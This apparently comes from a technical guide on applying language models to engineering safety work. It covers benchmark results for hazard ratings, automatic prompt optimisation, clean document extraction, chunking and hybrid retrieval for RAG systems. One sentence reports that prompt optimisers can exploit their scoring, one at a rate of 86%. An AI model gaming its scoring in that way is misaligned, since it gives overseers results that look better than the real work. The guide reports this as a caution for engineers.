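| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.178 | 0.247 | 23.7% | 53.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.135 | 0.113 | 13.2% | 14.0% |

Asking for written reasoning lowered the ASIL macro-F1 of seven of the nine models. The most dangerous error, rating a function QM (no special safety level needed) when it does need one, also became much more common. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A to C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

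Accuracy would have hidden this, because it rose for at least six models when they wrote out their reasoning, presumably because QM is so common in the data that choosing it more often raises the score. Written reasoning did help eight of the nine models estimate how quickly the car must respond to the fault, so it has some use in a HARA. Some of the models also reason internally, and the experiment measured only the effect of asking for written reasoning on top of that. A team that wants written reasoning should compare the ratings with and without it.

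In an appendix, Wu and colleagues compare the models with a few hand-written rules. One rule assigns the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise bases severity on the difference in speed. Another rates controllability as C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within the preset safe distance, and as C0 otherwise. The rules scored 0.171 for ASIL, beating 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. They beat 12 on severity and none on exposure. On controllability they beat 13, including every model that wrote out its reasoning.

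These rules are far too crude for real work, and the best model beat them on every rating. Still, a firm that tests an LLM should write a similar set, because it takes only an afternoon to program and lets the firm check whether the model adds anything.

The model was weakest at judging controllability. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts judged the situation easy to control (C1), which gave ASIL B. The model chose C3, and this difference alone raised the rating to ASIL D. Overrating a hazard costs money, but the same misjudgement of what a driver can do in the time available can also produce a false QM rating, which can lead to deaths.

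The researchers conclude that models are better at describing hazards than at rating them, but this is true of only some parts of the description. When the prompt contained only examples, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, according to an LLM judge whose scores tracked those of certified engineers. But no model scored above 0.200 for describing the causal chain behind the event.

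Missing information in the input may explain some of that shortfall. In one published error, the expert's text describes the car going downhill and the model's output describes it on a straight road, but the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope. The output could still have included a question about the gradient.

SAFARI doesn't show how much the examples helped, because every prompt contained them. It also doesn't test fine-tuning, although Wu and colleagues had 1,600 training cases, far more than most firms will ever have. Developers have since released stronger models, but nobody appears to have published HARA results for them, so the scores are best read as a warning about which ratings to test first.

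### Letting software revise the prompt

People usually improve a prompt by looking at its errors and adding a sentence. Automatic prompt optimisation hands this work to software. In a well-known example, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a procedure that keeps a pool of prompts and improves them step by step:

1. Run one prompt on a few training cases (three at a time in the experiments) and score the answers.
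2. Give a language model the prompt, the answers, the scores and written comments on the errors, and have it write a revised prompt.
3. Run the revised prompt on the same cases, and discard it unless the score improves.
4. Score each surviving prompt on all the validation cases and add it to the pool.
5. Choose the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one validation case, and repeat until the budget runs out.

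The selection in step 5 keeps a prompt that handles an unusual case well even if its average score is mediocre. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score. One starting prompt was a one-line instruction to produce a search query. The final version was about a page long and included advice such as searching for the wider region when the first document covers only one parish.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which trains a model's weights by having it make many attempts while a program rewards the good ones. On six general tasks, the small open-weight model Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 points with the original prompts, 54.9 with GEPA's prompts and 48.9 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average, but reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics.

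Most engineering firms would consider fine-tuning on approved answers, which differs from reinforcement learning. Databricks reports that optimised prompts matched or beat models fine-tuned this way on business tasks. The company helped to develop GEPA, a prompt optimiser, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

The experiments used between 45 and 150 training examples per task, plus 45 to 300 for validation. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* mention gains from as few as three examples but recommend 30 to 300, split evenly between training and validation when there are fewer than 200. The guidance for DSPy, a software library that includes GEPA, is to aim for at least 300. The supplier with 120 approved HARA cases outside its final test could therefore use 60 to revise prompts and 60 to choose among them. The GEPA team also advises explaining each label, which is another reason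 to keep the experts' explanations.

Later tests of GEPA have had mixed results. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tried it on two newer open models. It raised the share of mathematics problems solved from 82.8% to 90.4% on one and from 85.2% to 90.8% on the other. It did not improve results on questions that require combining several documents, and on one model it returned the original prompt. According to *p1* (2026), GEPA also barely improved on the base model across a varied set of reasoning problems.

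An apparent gain can be luck, because the software tries many prompts on the same cases and keeps the winner. Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for how much better the winner will look even if no prompt is truly better:

apparent gain ≈ (σ / √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*)

Here *n* is the number of validation cases, *k* is the number of prompts tried, and σ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences in score. With 60 validation cases, 20 prompts and a σ of 0.24, the value the researchers measured in one run, luck alone would produce a gain of about 8 points. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because successive prompts resemble each other. In one run with a different optimiser, the score rose from 62.0 to 77.6 on the cases used for selection and then fell by 3.2 points on new ones. The supplier can use its 80 untouched test cases to detect gains that don't carry over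 to new cases.

The choice of score matters even more in safety work. An optimiser that maximises plain accuracy on cases like SAFARI's could well produce a prompt that rates too many events QM. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026), a paper on screening research literature, describes a remedy, penalising different errors differently during optimisation. For a HARA, rating an ASIL C event as QM should carry a far larger penalty than rating a QM event as A.

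An engineer should also read the prompt an optimiser selects, since optimisers can exploit the scoring. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) found that one earlier optimiser did this at a rate of 86%, compared with 37% for their own.

Prompts need to be tested again when the model changes. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimised on Qwen3 8B also improved GPT-4.1 mini's performance, but in *Beyond the Answer* (2026) hand-written prompts sometimes beat GEPA's on models other than the one used for optimisation. None of these studies involved hazard ratings, so a firm that optimises a HARA prompt will have to rely on its own testing.

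### Signs that prompting has reached its limit

The development score usually stops rising long before the team runs out of ideas for the prompt. After that, each new rule fixes one case and breaks another. In *SAGE* (2026), an optimiser working on one classification task kept adding rules until its prompt reached about 12,000 tokens, and that prompt did poorly on new cases. The prompts from two other methods levelled off near 3,000 tokens.

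To find out why a prompt fails, an engineer can manually paste the passage an expert would consult into the prompt for each failed case. If the answers become correct, the model lacked a fact, and the next step is retrieval.

If the answers are still wrong when the prompt contains the right passage and several similar examples, the problem is the model's judgement. Controllability in SAFARI seems to be an example, since the best model's macro-F1 for that rating was 0.216 even with three approved examples per prompt. A stronger model is worth trying before anything more elaborate. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check citations, GEPA improved the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but leading models with an ordinary prompt still did better. If the stronger model also fails, the firm can consider fine-tuning if it has enough labels. If it doesn't, engineers should make that rating themselves.

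## Preparing clean documents for retrieval

When a prompt fails because the model lacks a fact, retrieval can supply it, but only from documents that someone has loaded correctly. A clean collection contains only text that applies to the plant or product, matches the original, keeps each rule together with its conditions and records where and when the rule is valid. Spelling mistakes and ugly layout matter much less. These invented examples show how small defects become wrong answers:

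| Defect | Original | What the search returns | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost minus sign | Store the sealant below −10 °C | Store the sealant below 10 °C | A refrigerator at 5 °C is cold enough |
| Table row cut from its header | M16 bolt: 120 N·m oiled, 210 N·m dry | M16, 120, 210 | Tighten the oiled bolt to 210 N·m |
| Lost strikethrough | Test every 12 (struck out) 6 months | Test every 12 6 months | Test every 12 months |
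| Withdrawn limit still loaded | 90 °C in the 2019 edition, 80 °C since 2024 | The 2019 text, because its wording is closer to the question | The limit is 90 °C |

In the first three rows, the search finds the correct passage, but the extracted text contains an error. A citation makes the error more convincing, so the system should show the original page beside the extracted text.

### Choosing sources and editions

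For each kind of question, the firm should load the authoritative document. For a valve's test interval, that is the plant's approved test programme and the code it is based on. Training slides and old emails may repeat the interval, but each extra copy makes the search more likely to return an outdated one.

Even an authoritative document has pages that contain no rules. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) discarded pages that consisted mainly of exercises from seven volumes of US Department of Energy handbooks before searching them for help with exam questions. An exercise can closely resemble the user's question without containing the answer.

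The newest edition of a code isn't always the one that binds a plant, as the valve example showed. The person who controls the plant's documents should therefore list the binding editions, and developers should load only those. Editions that no longer apply belong in a separate archive, where engineers can still look up which limit applied to a repair in 2015. Amendments need particular care because they may replace one clause of a document that otherwise remains valid.

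Software can find identical files by comparing checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents. It shouldn't delete files that are merely similar, because two procedures that share 99% of their wording may be successive editions in which only a limit has changed. The software can list such pairs for someone who knows the documents to sort out.

### Extracting the text

The best source is usually the original Word file, spreadsheet or export from the engineering software. Fu and Gabriel wasted much of the effort in their turbine project by starting from a PDF when a structured export existed. A PDF mainly records where characters sit on a page, so a parser (a program that turns pages into structured text) often has to infer which words form a heading or a table row. A scan is only a picture, so software must also recognise the characters, which is called optical character recognition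 (OCR).

In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested parsers and general models on 4,317 pages of business and government documents. They counted an error as critical if it could mislead a reader. These errors include lost signs, changed units, column headers shifted by one place, and exponents turned into ordinary digits, so that 10⁵ becomes 105.

The top-ranked parser, LlamaParse Agentic Plus, made 0.63 critical errors per page. Claude Opus 5.5, which transcribed the pages directly, made 0.75. Another LlamaParse setting cost a seventh as much per page but made 2.65. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, the company behind LlamaParse, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The test pages included handwriting and poor scans, so a firm with clean PDFs should see fewer errors.

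Parsers can also misread clean pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows a pressure value that shifted by six orders of magnitude and a software timeout that became ten times longer. A short program can catch some of these errors by flagging values outside a plausible range, but it won't catch a limit of 80 °C that has become 90 °C.

Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, measured how such errors affect answers. They took 570 industrial documents, mostly of types that are hard to extract, and put the same questions to a RAG system loaded with either a perfect transcription or a parser's output. With PaddleOCR-VL, one of the better parsers, answer accuracy was lower than with the perfect transcription by 22 points on tables that ran across pages and by 32 points on complex multi-column layouts.

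The largest fall, 41 points, was on documents where formatting such as colour or strikethrough carries meaning. The search still found most of the necessary passages in these documents, but the parser had removed the formatting. In one contract, someone had struck out a delivery time of 90 days and replaced it with 60. The extracted text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the model's answer attributed the confusion to drafting errors.

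These figures probably overstate the loss on everyday questions, because the researchers handwrote the formatting questions about things like underlined or red text and included deliberately difficult questions about tables. Another language model graded the answers. Still, the pattern stayed much the same when they changed the search method or how the text was split, so later parts of a RAG system can't be relied on to repair bad extraction. In *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view at Ontario Power Generation, that extraction quality limits how well every later step can work.

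Parsers differ most on features that a firm may not think to test. In tests by Doulcet and colleagues on pages with strikethrough, the best parsers scored more than 90 out of 100 and several others scored below 30. A plant whose procedures contain marked-up changes should try several parsers on 20 or 30 of the marked-up pages before buying one.

### Tables, equations, units and drawings

Each table row should keep its headers when the document is split. One way is to write them into every row, as in "Bolt: M16; torque, oiled: 120 N·m; torque, dry: 210 N·m". This takes more tokens, but the row stays understandable almost wherever the split falls. When a table continues on the next page, the software should join the parts and remove the repeated header. Notes below a table should also stay with its rows, since a footnote such as "not for stainless steel" can limit where every value above it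 applies.

Equations can be written in LaTeX, which represents exponents and fractions in ordinary characters. Each equation should stay in the same passage as the definitions of its symbols. Units should remain as printed so that a reviewer can compare the text with the page, and any conversion should be added as a separate, labelled value.

Drawings are much harder to prepare for retrieval. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (Taiwo and Yusoff, 2026) tested four ways of splitting text from 60 company documents, including 20 piping and instrumentation diagrams, and all four worked poorly on the diagrams. A diagram uses lines to show which valve isolates which pump, and those lines are lost when software extracts only the labels.

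Giving the model page images instead of text has produced mixed results so far. When Sun and colleagues did this with GPT-5, a 2025 model, average accuracy on the retrieved pages fell from 73.5% to 52.9%, but it rose from 40.3% to 51.6% on documents where formatting carried meaning. Newer models may well do better. Where a service runs can also restrict the choice. De Costa and colleagues had to send charts to a less capable model because their main provider's image service ran outside Canada.

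For most drawings, it seems safer to index the title, revision, equipment numbers and a short description that an engineer has approved. A search can then find the drawing for an engineer to read. If the design software can export the connections shown in the drawing, indexing those is better still.

### Metadata

Metadata is information about a passage, stored beside it. It lets the search leave out text that doesn't apply, however well the wording matches. A record for a pump manual might contain:

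| Field | Example | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Edition and status | Edition 5, in force | Using a withdrawn limit |
| Validity | From 1 March 2024, no end date | Applying a rule before it takes effect |
| Plant and unit | North plant, unit 2 | Using another unit's limit |
| Component | Cooling pumps P-101 to P-104 | Using another pump's limit |
| Place in the source | Clause 6.4, page 31 | Giving an answer that nobody can check |
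| Access group | Operations and maintenance | Showing restricted text to a contractor |

Ontario Power Generation labels passages from its price applications to the regulator with their exhibit and year. According to de Costa and colleagues, a search across separate applications could combine evidence that is legally separate. Similarly, a search across documents for two reactor units could combine one unit's limits with the other's.

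A program can copy some metadata from the firm's document management system, but an engineer may have to work out which pumps a procedure covers. If nobody knows whether a document is still valid, it should stay out of the searchable collection until somebody confirms that it is. The firm also needs to set access rights when it loads the files, because a vector store doesn't automatically inherit the permissions of their original folders.

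### Cutting documents into chunks

Fixed-size chunking cuts the text after a set number of characters or tokens, usually with some overlap between neighbouring chunks. Structure-aware chunking cuts at the document's own boundaries, such as clauses and headings. Take an invented clause with a limit, a condition and an exception:

> 6.4 Bearing temperature. When a cooling pump runs above 50% load, its bearing temperature must not exceed 80 °C. The operator must stop the pump if it does. For the first 20 minutes after start-up, this limit rises to 95 °C.

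With fixed chunks of 160 characters and an overlap of 32, the clause becomes:

> 6.4 Bearing temperature. When a cooling pump runs above 50% load, its bearing temperature must not exceed 80 °C. The operator must stop the pump if it does. For

> st stop the pump if it does. For the first 20 minutes after start-up, this limit rises to 95 °C.

Suppose an operator asks whether to stop a cooling pump whose bearing is at 88 °C ten minutes after start-up. The opening chunk matches the question well because it mentions the cooling pump, the bearing and stopping. If the search returns only that chunk, the model's answer will probably be to stop the pump, which is wrong and could interrupt cooling unnecessarily. The other chunk contains the exception but doesn't mention a bearing or a cooling pump, so the search may rank it too low to return. If the search returned only that chunk, it would be unclear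 which limit "this limit" meant.

Structure-aware chunking keeps the clause whole and can add its place in the document:

> Cooling water manual, edition 5 > Pumps > 6.4 Bearing temperature. When a cooling pump runs above 50% load, its bearing temperature must not exceed 80 °C. If it does, the operator must stop the pump. For the first 20 minutes after start-up, this limit rises to 95 °C.

Real chunks are larger, which makes such cuts rarer. For chunks of *N* characters with an overlap of *v*, a clause of length *L* (between *v* and *N*) that starts at a random point has no chunk containing all of it with a probability of about

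(*L* − *v*) / (*N* − *v*)

Hwang and colleagues used 1,000-character chunks with a 200-character overlap. With these settings, the 224-character clause above would lose its exception or its heading about 3% of the time, but a 600-character clause would be incomplete in every chunk about half the time. Long clauses with several exceptions are therefore the most likely to be incomplete.

For their structure-aware version, Hwang and colleagues used software to split the text at headings. A heading had to be at least 0.8 points larger than the body text and either appear in the table of contents or begin with a section number. The software put the text between each heading and the next into one chunk, along with any figures, and these chunks averaged 1,435 characters.

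Some sections are too long for one chunk and others too short to be useful. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) describes splitting chunks above 1,100 tokens again and merging those below 100 with a neighbour. *TechRAG* (2026) describes a stricter rule for technical literature, under which chunks never split a paragraph or cross a section boundary. When the document's structure can't guide the cuts, *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) recommends chunks of 64 to 128 tokens for short factual answers and 512 to 1,024 for technical ones. A 64-token chunk would only just hold clause 6.4, so that size seems a poor choice for rules with exceptions.

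An exception to a clause may also be in another part of the document, so a chunk containing only that clause will not include it. The system in *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026), which drafts vehicle test scenarios from a UN regulation, detects cross-references such as "see paragraph 6.4" and links the paragraphs. It follows these links to at most 50 items per chunk, because the links in a heavily cross-referenced regulation could otherwise bring in most of the text.

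The evidence generally favours structure-aware chunking, but not on every measure. Taiwo and Yusoff scored each search by the reciprocal of the first relevant chunk's position, so first place earns 1 and second place 0.5. Structure-aware chunks averaged 0.644 and fixed-size chunks 0.575. But fixed-size chunks scored higher, 0.183 against 0.152, on a measure that also counts how many of the relevant chunks appear in the top five. This may be partly because overlapping chunks repeat material, which gives the search more relevant items to find.

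*StrucChunk* (2026) labels each chunk with its place in the document, as in the pump example. It reports covering every section of the EU's data protection law with 40.3% fewer chunks than a common method that splits at paragraph and line breaks. Having fewer chunks makes the index smaller but doesn't by itself make answers more accurate.

Findings outside engineering also conflict. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) cites a clinical study in which, with chunks adapted to the text, reviewers rated 87% of answers at least partly accurate, compared with 50% for fixed-size chunks. *Knowledge Compression via Question Generation* (2025) cites research in which plain 200-word chunks matched or beat chunks cut where the topic changed. Cutting by topic differs from cutting by clause, so that result is only weak evidence against structure-aware chunking.

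Splitting numbered standards and procedures by clause is the sensible starting point because it keeps conditions and exceptions together. The firm should test this method against fixed-size chunks using its own questions. It should repeat the comparison if it fine-tunes the model, because Hwang and colleagues found that the better method changed after fine-tuning.

### Knowledge graphs as another form of the source

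Yasuno (2026), in *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs*, built a knowledge graph from Japan's technical standards for rivers and sediment control. Yasuno curated its 200 items, called nodes, and the 268 relations between them by hand in four spreadsheet-style files. Of the nodes, 141 represent the documents' structure, such as chapters and sections, and the other 59 represent engineering concepts, including 20 types of structure and eight hazards.

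The 11 types of relation record, for example, which structure protects against which hazard, what technique it requires, which process step precedes another and where the standard describes each item. A user can therefore ask which structures protect against landslides and which chapters cover them, even if no single passage contains the whole answer. Ordinary chunks are poorly suited to such questions.

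A drawback of such a graph is that it leaves out most of the document's wording. Clause 6.4, for example, might become "cooling pump requires bearing temperature check" and "described in clause 6.4". The 80 °C limit, the load condition and the start-up exception would be missing unless an expert entered each one and linked it correctly.

Yasuno's results include failures consistent with this. On a question about emergency inspections of sediment-control dams, the graph supplied loosely related material and the answer scored 0 out of 3. On two questions that needed a specific coefficient or threshold, the same model scored 3 without the graph and 1 with it. These are single questions, but they suggest that a graph of relations can interfere with answering questions that require a number.

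A language model can draft the graph. *SSKG Hub* (2026) describes a platform for sustainability standards where a model extracts relations as subject, predicate and object, one per line. The software flags and skips malformed lines. It can't detect a well-formed line that is false, such as one that attaches a limit to the wrong pump, so an expert still has to check the relations against the text.

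*Exploring Structural Complexity in Normative RAG with Graph-based approaches* (2026), a study of European telecommunications standards, finds no consensus yet on the best way to index such documents. A firm can start by splitting documents into clause-sized chunks and linking clauses that refer to each other. A program can detect most of these references. A hand-built graph makes sense if engineers often ask about relations, as long as each relation is linked to the clause it came from.

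### Estimating the expert hours

Building a RAG collection requires no labelled examples, but it does require people who know the documents. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* assigns loading and chunking to data experts and developers. They can run the parser and spot broken text, but it takes a document controller and an engineer to determine which of two limits applies to unit 2. Sagor and colleagues had four researchers manually review their collection of at least 600 documents on industrial 3D printing, which ranged from research articles to material datasheets.

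Sun and colleagues describe a useful way to check extracted pages. Annotators corrected the text, other people inspected it, and senior reviewers then examined a random sample of about 10%, drawn separately from each document type. If accuracy in the sample fell below 98%, the whole batch went back for another review. About two thirds of the documents needed one or two rounds of correction before they met the standard.

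Sampling by type matters because extraction errors cluster, for example in scans from one machine or tables from one supplier. But a 98% pass mark is a weak guarantee for safety limits. If a firm samples 250 of 2,500 pages and finds five faulty ones, the batch passes, though it probably contains about 50 faulty pages. Even if the sample had no faults, the batch could still contain up to about 30 faulty pages, at 95% confidence. An engineer should therefore check every page that contains a safety limit and use sampling only for the rest.

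Suppose a plant has 150 documents with 3,000 pages in total, of which 500 contain limits. The times below are assumptions that a firm can replace after a day's trial:

| Task | Amount | Time each | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm authority, edition and validity | 150 documents | 15 minutes | 38 |
| Check every page with limits | 500 pages | 3 minutes | 25 |
| Check a sample of the other pages | 250 pages | 2 minutes | 8 |
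| **Total** | | | **71** |

Corrections and repeat checks could easily double this, but it would still be far less than the 400 hours that the 200 labelled hazard analyses required. Parsing all 3,000 pages with the top-ranked parser would cost $84, at $0.028 per page, so a cheaper parser makes little sense if it gives the engineers more errors to find.

A language model can help to choose which pages to check, but it shouldn't approve them. Doulcet and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, a page and two faulty transcriptions of it, and in 29% of comparisons it preferred the one with the more serious error. It is probably better to run two different parsers and send an engineer every number on which their outputs differ, although this will miss errors that both parsers make.

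## Building the search and answering from what it finds

Once the documents are clean and cut into chunks, a RAG system handles each question in seven steps:

1. Take the user's question and, if necessary, rewrite it as one or more search queries.
2. Filter out chunks that don't apply, such as those from a withdrawn edition.
3. Search the remaining chunks by keyword and by embedding.
4. Merge the two ranked lists and re-rank the best candidates with a slower, more accurate model.
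5. Add the top passages to the language model's input, with their titles, editions and page numbers.
6. Have the model write an answer that cites a passage for each statement.
7. If the passages don't contain the answer, tell the user so.

*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes a system of this kind for European drone rules, which can use a small model to split a compound question into separate queries. Other systems have a model write a hypothetical answer and search for text that resembles it. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), which describes an entry in a retrieval competition, shows no clear benefit from this method, with scores on 15 topics of 2.333 out of 3 without it and 2.267 with it. Rewriting a question can also drop a part number or a condition, so it seems wise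 to search for the original question as well.

The filter should run before the search. If the software finds the ten best chunks and then discards nine from other editions, the model has only one left to work with. Users might not set the filter themselves. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026) gave engineers a menu for choosing one railway specification, but in the first round of tests nobody chose one. For a plant with two reactor units, it would be safer to make the unit a required field.

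### Why keyword and embedding search work better together

The usual keyword method, BM25, gives a chunk points for each query word it contains:

BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* × |D| / *L*))

The sum runs over the words *t* in the query Q. For each word, *f* is the number of times it occurs in chunk D. |D| is the chunk's length in words, and *L* is the average chunk length. IDF(*t*) = ln(*N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of chunks and *n* is the number that contain the word, so rare words add more to the score. The constant *k* limits how much repetitions of a word add to the score, and *b* controls the penalty for long chunks. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), a comparison of search methods, sets *k* to 1.2 and *b* to 0.75.

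Embedding search usually ranks chunks by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the embedding of the query, q, and that of the chunk, d, point in the same direction:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …) / (√(q₁² + q₂² + …) × √(d₁² + d₂² + …))

Suppose a mechanic types "SK-4471 leaking", where SK-4471 is the part number of a seal. The collection has 10,000 chunks with an average length of eight words. Five chunks contain "SK-4471" and 200 contain "leaking", which gives IDFs of 7.60 and 3.91. This example uses invented embeddings of three numbers each, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. The query's embedding is (3, 1, 1), and chunks A, B and C have embeddings (2, 1, 0), (3, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3).

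| Chunk | BM25 | Cosine similarity | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. If SK-4471 drips, replace it today. | 8.47 (1st) | 0.94 (2nd) | 0.0325 |
| B. If SK-4417 is leaking, replace it within a week. | 3.72 (3rd) | 0.95 (1st) | 0.0323 |
| C. Store 2 holds SK-4471 on shelf 14, row B. | 7.23 (2nd) | 0.57 (3rd) | 0.0320 |

Embedding search ranks chunk B first because its wording is closest to the query's, even though it covers a different seal, whose part number has two digits swapped. Part numbers often have little effect on an embedding. A mechanic who followed chunk B would leave the leak for up to a week.

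BM25 ranks the right chunk, chunk A, first only because it is shorter than the note about the shelf. BM25 doesn't match "drips" with "leaking", though they mean the same thing here. If the mechanic typed "water under the pump shaft" instead, chunk A would share no words with the query and score zero, while embedding search might still find it.

Reciprocal rank fusion computes the merged score by adding 1 / (60 + rank) for each list. It uses ranks because the two kinds of score have different scales. Ontario Power Generation instead uses a weighted average of the scores, so its engineers must choose the weight. With either method, the software must treat "SK-4471", "SK 4471" and "SK4471" as the same word, or the keyword search will miss some of them.

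Tests on engineering documents support combining keyword search with embedding search. When Russo and colleagues added BM25, a keyword method, to embedding search, results improved on every measure with both embedding models they tried. *Automating Information Extraction and Retrieval for Industrial Spare Parts Pooling* (2026) describes the same combination for finding parts by reference, name or description.

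Even embedding search is very sensitive to wording. Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, tested a system on manuals from the shipbuilder Fincantieri, using 25 sets of fault symptoms. When questions used the manuals' own terms, the top four results included the right passage 41% of the time. When the researchers replaced technical terms with looser synonyms, this fell to 19%. Many of the procedures describe similar symptoms, which makes them hard to tell apart. Automatically adding synonyms from a list of the plant's terms to the query might recover some of the loss.

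### When a plain keyword index is enough

In some collections nearly every question contains an exact identifier. Xu (2026), in *Index Light, Reason Deep*, tested 1,323 questions on about 450 pages of bridge drawings. BM25 placed the right page in the top three 68.0% of the time, compared with 30.7% for embeddings. Drawings of similar bridges have similar embeddings, but BM25 can tell them apart by matching their numbers.

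The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. A model wrote the questions, and 82.9% of them contained identifying details such as a drawing number. The two methods also searched different text. BM25 searched titles, category labels and the words on the page, while the embeddings represented a model's descriptions of the pages. Xu's company has a commercial interest in the method.

Keyword search also needs clean text. For a scanned steel catalogue, an index made from the contents page put the right page in the top three results 65.6% of the time. Adding badly recognised text from the other pages cut this to 24.7%.

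A plain keyword index is likely to be enough when engineers search by tag number, alarm code or clause, and the documents use consistent terms. It needs no embedding model, and if engineers read the pages themselves, it needs no language model either. It works less well across several manufacturers' manuals, where terms can differ. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) notes that one aircraft maker may call a part a "washer" and another a "spacer". A firm can test whether keyword search is enough by running 50 real questions through its existing document search before it builds anything more.

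### What a vector store does

A vector store holds each chunk's embedding with an identifier that leads back to the text and metadata. Its size is easy to estimate. If each embedding has 1,024 numbers of four bytes, 100,000 chunks take

100,000 × 1,024 × 4 = 409,600,000 bytes

or about 0.4 GB, plus the text itself. This fits in a laptop's memory. The plant with 3,000 pages in the earlier example might have 12,000 chunks, whose embeddings would take about 50 MB.

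Exact search compares the query's embedding with every stored embedding, so it always finds the closest ones. For 100,000 chunks this takes about 100 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second.

Approximate nearest-neighbour search saves time by checking only some of the stored embeddings. HNSW, a common method, links each embedding to others nearby and arranges them in layers. The search starts in the top layer, which has few embeddings, and keeps moving to a neighbour closer to the query. It then repeats this in each layer below, exploring more widely at the bottom. Immordino and colleagues allow 32 links per embedding and set the parameter that controls how widely the search explores to 128. With higher settings, the search finds more of the true nearest neighbours but takes longer.

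Very large collections need approximate search. The RMIT team's collection had about 922 million chunks. Their embeddings would take about 944 GB even at 256 four-byte numbers each, and the team used a method designed to search from disk. Few plants have nearly this much text. Immordino and colleagues use exact search as their baseline for safety analysis, and it is a sensible default for most engineering firms because approximate search can miss passages that exact search would find.

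### Re-ranking and assembling the passages

The software computes a chunk's embedding before anyone asks a question, so the embedding can't reflect which details will matter. A re-ranker partly corrects this. The most common kind is a cross-encoder, which *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) describes as a model that processes the query and a chunk together and gives the pair a relevance score.

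A cross-encoder runs once for every chunk it scores, so most systems use it only on a shortlist. In *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, the combined search finds 50 candidates and the re-ranker reduces them to ten. *Derivation Prompting* (2026) describes a collection of fewer than 100 chunks, where a cross-encoder could score them all and consistently beat embeddings.

Immordino and colleagues use a re-ranker that needs less computation and stores an embedding for every token in a chunk. It finds the most similar token in the chunk for each token in the query, then adds up these similarities. This compares details such as part numbers more directly than a single embedding can. A simple rule that moves chunks without the requested part number to the bottom of the list would be even more dependable.

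The team must then decide how many passages to pass to the model. Ha and colleagues searched a 961-page maintenance manual for the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. The first result was the right page 69% of the time. The top three results included 88% of the right pages, and the top five included 93%. Extra passages increase the chance of including the right one, but they also add irrelevant text that the model may use by mistake.

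Near-duplicate passages waste some of the space. To avoid them, Immordino and colleagues choose passages one at a time, favouring those that are similar to the query but different from the passages already chosen. In safety documents this could leave out something important, because a rule for normal operation and its exception for start-up may have almost the same wording. Removing old editions with the filter and keeping the penalty for near-duplicates small should reduce this risk.

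Their system then fills a block of about 12,000 characters with passages in order of rank, giving each an identifier, section title, source and page number. The block should also include any clauses linked to these passages.

### Answering with citations, or refusing

The prompt should restrict the model to the passages supplied. Immordino and colleagues also save the whole input for each answer, so a reviewer can later see what evidence the model had.

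Teams need to check the answers as well as the search, because finding the right passage doesn't guarantee a supported answer. Immordino and colleagues tested three wordings of questions about five chunks. When the wording closely matched the source, the search put the right chunk first every time, but only half of the answers were fully supported by the passages and citations. It isn't clear from the published categories what was wrong with the other half, and the test is far too small to give a reliable rate.

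A program can do part of this checking by confirming that each cited passage was in the input and that every number in the answer appears in the passage cited for it. It would catch an answer that changed "today" to "within 3 days", but not one that left out a condition.

Refusal is harder to get right. One approach, refusing when the best similarity score is low, would fail in the seal example, where the chunk for the wrong seal scored 0.95 and the chunk for the right one scored 0.94. Any threshold that let through the right chunk would let through the wrong one too.

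*ARIA*, the engineering teaching assistant, rejected 58 of 60 off-topic questions and answered all 20 relevant ones. These questions tested whether it could recognise the subject of a question, which is much easier than recognising that a passage on the right subject lacks the answer. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* tested that harder case by adding eight questions whose answers weren't in the documents to 42 that the system could answer.

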